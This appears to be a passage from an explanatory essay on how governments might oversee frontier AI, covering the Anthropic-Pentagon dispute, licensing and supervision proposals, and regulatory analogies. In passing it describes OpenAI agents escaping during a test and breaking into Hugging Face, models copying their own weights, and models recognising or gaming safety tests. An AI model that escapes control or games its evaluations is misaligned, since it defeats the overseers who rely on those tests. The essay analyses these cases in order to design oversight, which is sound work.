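This is a good argument for a fast first step. But it doesn't explain why officials couldn't tell Anthropic what worried them, since the company's engineers were best able to repair the safeguards. Urgency also fades, so an official who may have no time for a hearing on the first day has plenty by the tenth.

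American courts have rejected the argument from urgency before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He believed the army would run short of weapons if he waited for Congress. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, by 6 to 3, because no law authorised the seizure and Congress had declined to give presidents that power.

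Congress could avoid the choice between a slow process and an improvised one by writing an emergency power into law in advance. It could model the power on the temporary restraining order, which lets a federal judge order someone to stop doing something before hearing their side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June but would have had to justify the suspension to a judge by 26 June.

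### What lawyers and judges add

A technically brilliant agency could still use its power arbitrarily, and lawyers and judges supply several protections that engineers can't.

A court's most basic check is to ask what law allows the decision. Hegseth's announcement forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but neither statute gives him that power. After Anthropic sued, the government's lawyers described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly, as a ban on supplying products for national security systems.

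Advance notice lets a company correct mistakes before they do damage. The 2018 law normally requires officials to warn a supplier and hear its answer first, but lets them delay these steps when there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth said there was one. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he had told Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond afterwards. But if Michael had shown Anthropic his memo before the designation, the company could have explained that it has no access to models the military has installed.

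Courts also hold officials to the reasons they had when they acted. In California the government cited an angry internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying. The press published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so it can't have been one of his reasons. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, argued to the D.C. Circuit in October that the Pentagon reached its conclusion first and looked for a justification later (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it.

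The demand for evidence mattered most in this dispute. For months the Pentagon told the public that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, but when questioned in court, it could not describe how the company would do so after delivery. Judges can read secret evidence in private, so secrecy alone does not excuse a government from producing any.

An appeal lets other judges correct a mistake, including one in the company's favour, but judges may still disagree. Of the four judges who gave final rulings, two sided with Anthropic and two with the Pentagon, although Judge Lin applied a different statute from the others.

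### What judicial review costs

Anthropic waited more than six months for the D.C. Circuit's main ruling while the designation stayed in force. When the court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company with Anthropic's revenue can survive such a wait and pay lawyers in two cities, but a start-up might have accepted the Pentagon's terms within a week. Companies can also sue to delay a justified order, and even a short delay could be serious if the model is dangerous.

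The other drawback is that judges have to rule on technology they may not understand. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both remarks are true of every frontier model, so neither is a reason for the Pentagon to exclude one developer and keep buying from its competitors. An engineer on the court's staff could have quickly explained this to the judges.

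From 1984, American courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

At the hearing in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of the danger of relying on judges. She expected Congress to legislate on AI one day and inevitably leave gaps, and she doubted that it would want judges to fill them. A few months later, an error in an air pollution case gave her view some support. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and the court had to issue a correction.

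*Loper Bright* changes less than this suggests, because it applies to the meaning of laws, not to findings of fact. Suppose a statute makes developers report any model "capable of copying itself without human help", and a model copies its weights to another computer but can't pay to keep that computer running. A judge would decide whether the phrase covers this model, but would accept the agency's finding that the model copied itself in 3 of 10 tests if the agency had reasonable evidence for it. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a technical term, and judges then check mainly that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set.

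The end of deference also protects companies and the public from officials who stretch old laws. Under deference, an administration could announce that a 2018 export law covers every AI model and expect judges to accept any reasonable-sounding argument. The change mostly hurts agencies that want to apply a broad law sensibly to something new. For frontier AI, Congress could keep most of the benefit by stating clearly who may define technical terms and paying for independent experts for judges to consult. Federal judges may already appoint their own expert witnesses but rarely do.

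### Approval by Congress

Neither court could decide whether the United States should allow AI to watch its citizens or kill without human approval. Judges can enforce the limits that Congress has set, but Congress has set few limits on these uses. Amodei was using a contract to set limits that the law did not, and Hegseth wanted the executive to decide.

Some proposals would have legislators decide instead. In 2023 two Democrats, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, introduced a bipartisan bill that would have denied funding to any AI system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Oakland, Seattle and other cities have passed ordinances, promoted by the American Civil Liberties Union, that require the police to publish a report on any new surveillance tool and get the city council's approval before using it.

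A federal version would require Congress to approve each major government use of AI, such as searching private data on the whole population or letting weapons choose human targets. This would mainly change what happens when politicians disagree. At present, a president can start using AI for surveillance unless Congress passes a law against it. Because the president can veto that law, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a determined president. If the law required approval first, the president would need a majority in both chambers to begin.

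Approval would not require revealing military secrets, because congressional committees already discuss intelligence programmes behind closed doors. Requiring it only for a list of perhaps five or six uses, with a way to add more, would let officials adopt ordinary tools, such as mail-sorting programs, quickly. In wartime, a president might claim that the Constitution gives presidents sole authority over weapons, but Congress could still refuse to pay for them.

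Legislators might approve too much. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one dissenting vote. Four presidents have since used that authority, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. An approval for AI should therefore expire after two or three years, as some surveillance powers do. Its supporters would then have to defend it again once people know how officials have used it.

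The same administration has begun using supply chain powers against other AI companies. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe new federal restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a sign that such powers are becoming more important. A foreign developer is much closer to the kind of target Congress had in mind when it wrote these laws. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, officials could use the 2018 law against an American company for openly training its model to refuse.

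## Licensing and supervision by public agencies

When the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, no American law specified who could stop a dangerous model, on what evidence, or how the developer could respond. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for such a law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems lost access to it overnight.

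Congress could give public agencies oversight of frontier AI in two main ways. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before it releases a model. Under supervision, officials monitor a company continuously and have discretion to act on what they find. The government would need its own engineers for either approach.

### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. Anthropic previously supported only disclosure rules, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which tests a law should require. Mythos's hacking ability convinced Amodei that it was time for binding rules. He would model them on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers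 in it.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in a framework alongside the essay. The process would have five steps:

1. The law would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.
2. The developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish the results when it released a more capable model, and a general risk report every six months.
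3. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the uncensored reports, examine the most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. This could be a private organisation or a government agency.
4. A government agency would review all this. It could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
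5. The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use.

Amodei wants protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic's framework lists several optional safeguards that legislators can combine. The agency might have to ask a court for every penalty. In an emergency it could issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the court upheld it. The agency might also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it could be barred from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Developers could get a fast judicial review.

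Despite the comparison with aircraft, this falls short of a licence. A manufacturer must wait for the FAA to approve a design, whereas a developer could release a model unless the agency stopped it. The framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before the release. The evaluator's published review would cover a six-monthly report, and Anthropic was releasing a new version of Mythos about every ten weeks in mid-2026, so two versions could reach customers between reviews.

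The ban on using the agency's own assessment would stop a president's appointee from inventing a danger. The June shutdown would probably have failed this test, since it relied on a report from Amazon. But suppose the agency's engineers discovered that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus, and both the developer and the evaluator had missed it. Unless the agency was itself the evaluator, its engineers could only tell others about it. Congress could let the agency act on its own tests if the agency published them or showed them to a judge.

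OpenAI had proposed a weaker plan eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that policymakers would still have to build most of the institutions OpenAI's plan needs. Anthropic's plan has a similar problem, and the company admits that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Its plan would give developers six months from the law's enactment to engage an evaluator.

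### What he added in November

Control over releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also covers models before release. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release, but it would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process".

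Evaluators would also work inside each developer with roughly the same access as an employee. The last two of the five principles concern speed. One would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and the other would moderate progress across the whole industry.

To slow self-improvement, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says the wait could last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, which is about a fifth of the time between its Mythos releases. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up most or all of that time. Because the longer wait would delay a developer much more, there is reason to apply it to every developer at once.

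Blocking training is harder to justify than blocking a release, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They could examine the previous model's behaviour and the company's plans and security. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January partly to protect the weights better, and an inspector can assess that kind of protection before training begins.

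### Objections to licensing

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's departing AI adviser, said in July that there would be no "FDA for AI" under Trump. He told the Financial Times that making developers use lawyers to get each release approved would put "sand in the gears" (reported in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). He has a point about cost and delay, and officials who fear blame may also be too cautious.

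In March the administration asked Congress to regulate AI through the agencies that already oversee each sector, and not to create a single rule-making body for it (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). This makes sense for a program that reads X-rays, since a health regulator knows what a wrong diagnosis can do. But no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. Banking, energy and health officials would also each have to test the same model for hacking ability.

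The White House has also intervened. In May Trump postponed a draft order that would have let developers give the government 90 days of access before a launch. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, although Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had compared the plan to the FDA three weeks earlier. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because the FDA can't drop its approval process whenever drug companies find it inconvenient. The draft would also have assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency, so few outsiders could have examined the results.

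A few weeks later officials forced Anthropic's models offline. In September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president" (Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*). American developers can therefore release a model without permission but can't know whether officials will let it stay available. A licensing law would need lawyers too, but it would specify what evidence developers must submit.

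Libertarians worry about who would hold the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said after the June shutdown that the administration's priority seemed to have become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Secrecy makes such favouritism hard to detect. By August the government was developing a new process for checking advanced models but kept many details confidential, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026). Thierer's objection is a good reason to insist on judicial review and equal standards, which would reduce the danger of favouritism.

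Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk reports and tests but asks how they would be enforced. He fears that a company could follow the wording of the rules while ignoring their purpose. For example, he says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their position is easier to understand if no available test can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, because a licence would then reassure the public without protecting it.

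### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has a strong safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American airliner killed more than one passenger. This is partly because engineers can estimate the risk of a crash. They design aircraft so that a failure that would cause one should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate that rate from data on how often parts fail. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model.

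The FAA leaves most of the checking to manufacturers. It has long authorised their employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing has run a unit of such employees since 2009. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

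The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could tilt its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, to push the nose down automatically. During development, the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had described the system in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, which made it difficult for officials to see how much MCAS had changed.

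In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that the FAA itself did. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

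Faulty sensor data set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Between them, FAA staff estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

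The FAA gained plenty of expertise by putting Boeing's engineers in charge of certification, but those engineers worked for a company with a deadline. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and by penalising managers who pressure them. An AI agency with too few staff would also be tempted to let a developer's employees run the tests, so an AI law could include both rules from the start. It should also require developers to report any important change made after a test, since they can alter a model much faster than Boeing could alter a plane.

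By the time the FAA responded to the first crash, its own staff had identified the danger, so more engineers would not have helped unless the agency was prepared to ground a popular plane.

### Wills's case for supervision

A certifier mainly checks whether a product meets a published standard. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills doubts that fixed standards can keep up with AI. He would prohibit companies from training models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision.

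Officials would receive regular reports, read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at every level. This access would let them see what a developer does with a model before announcing it. At first, officials might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they discovered a serious danger, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, withdraw a company's licence.

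If a new model learned to recognise its safety tests, a rigid rule might only require the developer to run the old tests and report a good score. A supervisor could ask for better tests the following week. But that freedom would also let an official hold up a model because she disliked its owner. Wills acknowledges this risk and adds others: supervisors may become too close to companies that could offer them higher salaries, developers may not know what officials expect of them, and hackers may attack the agency to steal companies' secrets.

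*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. It argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first condition is easiest to meet for a developer's internal use of models, where the dangers change quickly and outsiders see little. It is harder to meet for a test with a clear pass mark, which an ordinary licence could enforce with less discretion. The second depends on how well a country controls its officials, so supervision could be right for some governments and too risky for others.

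### Examiners in banks and inspectors in reactors

Wills takes his model from banking. The largest American banks have permanent teams of government examiners, who often work on site. They review loans, read board papers and question managers. They then score the bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market changes.

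When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a written demand to correct it. If the bank doesn't, they can move on to formal orders, fines and limits on growth. The scores examiners give banks are secret, and a bank may not publish its own. Secrecy prevents a bad score from starting a panic and encourages managers to speak openly, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether the examiners are doing their job.

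The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at every nuclear power plant, usually at least two. They walk around the plant, read the control room's logs and watch safety tests. They can go almost anywhere without notice, and the owner is not allowed to warn workers that they are coming. The commission normally moves them within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. It grades problems by colour, from green to red, and a published chart links the grades to its response, which can range from extra inspections to a shutdown.

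An inspector at an AI developer could do similar work by reading the records of what AI agents did and watching tests as they ran. The non-profits that now have staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI do some of this, but only because the companies agreed to it. A frontier developer may change its model, safeguards and tests in a few months, whereas a reactor's design hardly changes for decades, so the inspectors would need to keep training or return regularly to technical work.

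Being close to a problem doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act on it. In 2001 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection, but then let it run until February 2002. Workers soon discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed in large part to limit the owner's financial losses. The commission's chairman disputed this.

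### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, published a review of how the agency had overseen Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors had warned the bank many times, and when it failed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 the bank's own model had shown that rising interest rates would cost it more than its limits allowed, but the bank changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

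Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and for too long they rated its management and its access to cash as satisfactory. But the review also found that they did too little about the problems they had identified. In the second half of 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to improvements, but they had not finished it when the bank collapsed.

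The review blamed a culture in which supervisors kept collecting evidence and sought consensus before acting. Staff reported pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Reluctance to act was therefore a bigger problem than lack of knowledge, although better knowledge would have made the danger look more urgent. Barr had an interest in this conclusion, since he favoured stricter supervision and traced the change in culture to his predecessor's time. But the Government Accountability Office also found that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to escalate.

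Automatic rules can help hesitant officials act. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. This rule didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's official capital figures left out most of its losses on bonds. An AI law could instead base the trigger on supervisors' findings. For example, if a developer left a serious finding unresolved for 60 days, it could not release its next model unless the head of the agency published a reason for allowing it. The developer could challenge the finding in court, but delay would no longer be the easiest choice for officials.

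### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to supervising frontier developers by law. Its strictest rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Anthropic later proposed for the United States. Developers must notify the Commission of such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can hire outside experts to help. If a developer breaks the rules or a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer may answer the accusations before it is fined and may challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

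A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval. Under the voluntary code of practice, it normally sends the office a safety report by the time of release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

By 2025 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included technical specialists, lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI, so only some of them can examine a model. The Commission pays on its own scales, without an exemption like the one that helped the UK hire engineers. To make up for having too few technical staff, it has offered contractors about €9 million to develop and run tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

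The law also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts independent of AI developers. The panel can formally warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk, and the office can then investigate. Outside scientists can therefore start a case that officials might prefer to avoid, though the Commission still decides how to respond.

It is too early to judge how well the office enforces the law. It gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, a year after developers' duties began, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the EU's law on social media and other online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, two years before it imposed a fine in December 2025. If AI cases take as long, a developer will have released many newer models before a case ends, and the power to restrict a model quickly will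 matter more than the fine.

The office is not independent of the Commission, whose members are politicians who also negotiate trade with the United States. Trump has threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies. The office's engineers might find good grounds to withdraw an American model, but the commissioners would have to decide whether withdrawing it was worth a trade dispute.

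### Who can dismiss the experts

An American agency would face a similar difficulty if its engineers wanted to block a model whose developer was friendly with the president. The engineers could do little if the president could replace the agency's head with someone who would ignore them. But if nobody could replace the agency's head, voters who disagreed with the agency would have no remedy.

Congress used to compromise by creating agencies led by several commissioners, beginning in 1887, and letting the president dismiss the commissioners of many of these agencies only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition.

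On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that decision by 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the commission, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three powers the court regards as executive: making rules that bind private parties, deciding cases inside the agency, and suing in federal court on the government's behalf. An AI agency with any of these powers would probably need a head whom the president could dismiss at will.

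Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as democratic, writing that officials the president can dismiss stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Texas Standard). The argument has some force, since Americans can vote out a president but not a trade commissioner. But they have one vote to judge everything a president does, and few would notice that an official had lost her job over one AI model. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the founders disagreed about it. She predicted chaos as lower courts tried to apply the ruling to other officials.

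The Federal Reserve kept its protection. On the same day, the court voted 5 to 4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continued. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says that the administration had not let Cook argue her case before dismissing her. The court also relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim.

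| Arrangement | Gain in technical independence | Loss of electoral control | Position after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-service protection for staff | Testers can report unwelcome results without losing their jobs | A new government inherits staff it did not choose and can't easily replace | Still in force, but open to challenge |
| Fixed term for the head, with dismissal only for a good reason | The head can rule against a company the president favours | A president whom voters have rejected can leave behind an agency head for years | Probably unconstitutional for an agency with enforcement powers |
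| Dismissal by the president at will | None | None, because the president can change the agency's course at once | Now the general rule |
| Review by the legislature | Some protection from the president, but more exposure to legislators and lobbyists | Very little, because elected members have the last word | Allowed, if Congress acts through a new law |

A fixed term does little to keep officials in office without protection from dismissal. The head of the FAA has a five-year term, but Michael Whitaker, whom the Senate confirmed in October 2023, left when Trump took office in January 2025. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had legal protection, but Trump still dismissed one in June 2025. The commission's reactor inspectors kept their jobs, but the commissioners decide how the agency uses its strongest powers.

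Civil-service protection is the most useful arrangement for the engineers. If an agency's head overrules them, they can at least put their objections in writing, and Congress can ask for the documents later. The protection may not last, because the Trump administration has moved to make about 50,000 federal employees in policy jobs easier to dismiss, and the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may affect civil servants too. Protection can also shield people who do poor work or no longer have the right skills. DeJonge Schulman and Shriver (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 2*, argue that the American civil service is outdated and needs comprehensive reform. Congress could let an AI agency hire people and dismiss poor performers faster, while prohibiting it from dismissing anyone over a test result.

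Congressional review is slow. Under a 1996 law, both chambers can cancel a new regulation by simple majority, but the president can veto the cancellation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't reverse an agency's decision without giving the president a chance to veto the reversal. Legislators are also poorly placed to review the test results of individual models. They would do better to renew or change the agency's powers every two or three years.

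*Slaughter* also exposes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against favouritism. If the agency must ask a court before it blocks a model, a judge can protect a company that the president dislikes, but normally can't make the agency sue one that the president likes. A president could order the agency's head not to bring the case, and could dismiss anyone who refused. Congress could partly close the gap by letting state attorneys general sue when the federal agency does nothing. It could also require the agency to publish its engineers' findings even when it decides not to act.

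Congress might have more freedom to protect a body that only tests models and publishes the results, such as an American version of the British institute, because it would not make rules or punish anyone. But the court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision, so even this protection could fail.

The Congressional Research Service describes other ways for Congress to limit a president's control over a commission. Congress could require a quorum and, where each party has a set number of seats, more than a simple majority. On a five-member AI commission with three members from the president's party, requiring four votes for every decision would give the other party a say, but it would also let two members block an urgent decision.

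A president could respond by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has already dismissed Democratic members of several agencies. The effect on an AI commission would depend on whether developers could legally release a model without approval. If they needed a licence, a commission with too few members to act could not approve any models, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. Under Anthropic's framework, developers could keep releasing models because the commission would be unable to block them.

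## Private auditors and industry-funded regulators

There are two good reasons to let private experts check frontier models while the state sets the goals. A president cannot dismiss the head of a private company, and the company can pay engineers market salaries. Proposals for this differ mainly in who pays the experts and who can overrule them.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. He was running DeepMind at the time. In August he gave up running Google's AI work and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

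His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation: a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a government agency. The AI version would work like this:

1. Developers would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive engineers and computers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
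2. The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin.
3. Developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved.
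4. The body would update its tests about every three months. It would write them with developers at first, but later keep some secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
5. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.
6. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

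Defining frontier models by their test scores would catch a small but capable model like o1-mini, which a threshold based on the number of operations used in training can miss. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the rules covered it, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks.

The fifth step would amount to licensing. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory, as Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). The agency in Amodei's proposal could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

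Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Hassabis has no plan for models that turn out to be dangerous. That is true of the voluntary stage, but under the compulsory rules a model that failed the review could not go on sale. The larger gap, which other critics quoted by Mowshowitz noticed, is that a developer could avoid the review entirely by using a dangerous model only inside the company, perhaps to build an even more capable one.

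### The law behind FINRA

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and fines or expels members who break the rules. It could do little of this without the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets.

Under a 1938 law, brokers may form self-regulatory associations, such as FINRA, that register with the SEC. Federal law now requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to one, so a firm that FINRA expels usually can't keep doing so. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. Members can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't lawfully exercise that much power on its own.

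Without a similar law, an AI standards body could expel a developer but couldn't stop it from releasing models. Mowshowitz supports Hassabis's idea as better than doing nothing but adds, "You need an SEC to your FINRA."

Trump's officials considered putting the AI body under the SEC as well. Kahn says this is because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority over self-regulatory organisations, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees one for futures brokers. No law lets either agency supervise AI developers. Since *Slaughter*, a president could probably influence the AI body by replacing the SEC's commissioners.

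FINRA also does little to examine investments before they go on sale, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* notes. The AI body's main job would be to test products before release, so FINRA's experience is a limited guide to whether that body would work.

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, told reporters that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules properly. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers who sue over investments, so it has a reason to find fault, but anyone can check the public records it used.

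### How the plan lost the White House

Hassabis's essay was popular at first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation, although he has dismissed outside assessments of AI models as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an official version.

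In the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg told Trump by phone that he opposed the idea, according to a Politico report carried by Mint. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to drop the plan, only to appoint people who favoured light regulation. Hassabis's review could take 30 days, and Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a model's release "even by a month" would add significant risk to America's lead over China.

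Musk and Jensen Huang also spoke to Trump separately, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*. The three men mainly feared that the body would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their worry was reasonable, because developers that help write a test can make it suit their own methods. But Meta and Musk's company compete with those developers, and Nvidia may sell fewer chips if AI development slows. A draft executive order stalled in August (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

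OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then decided to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed their joint work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce anything.

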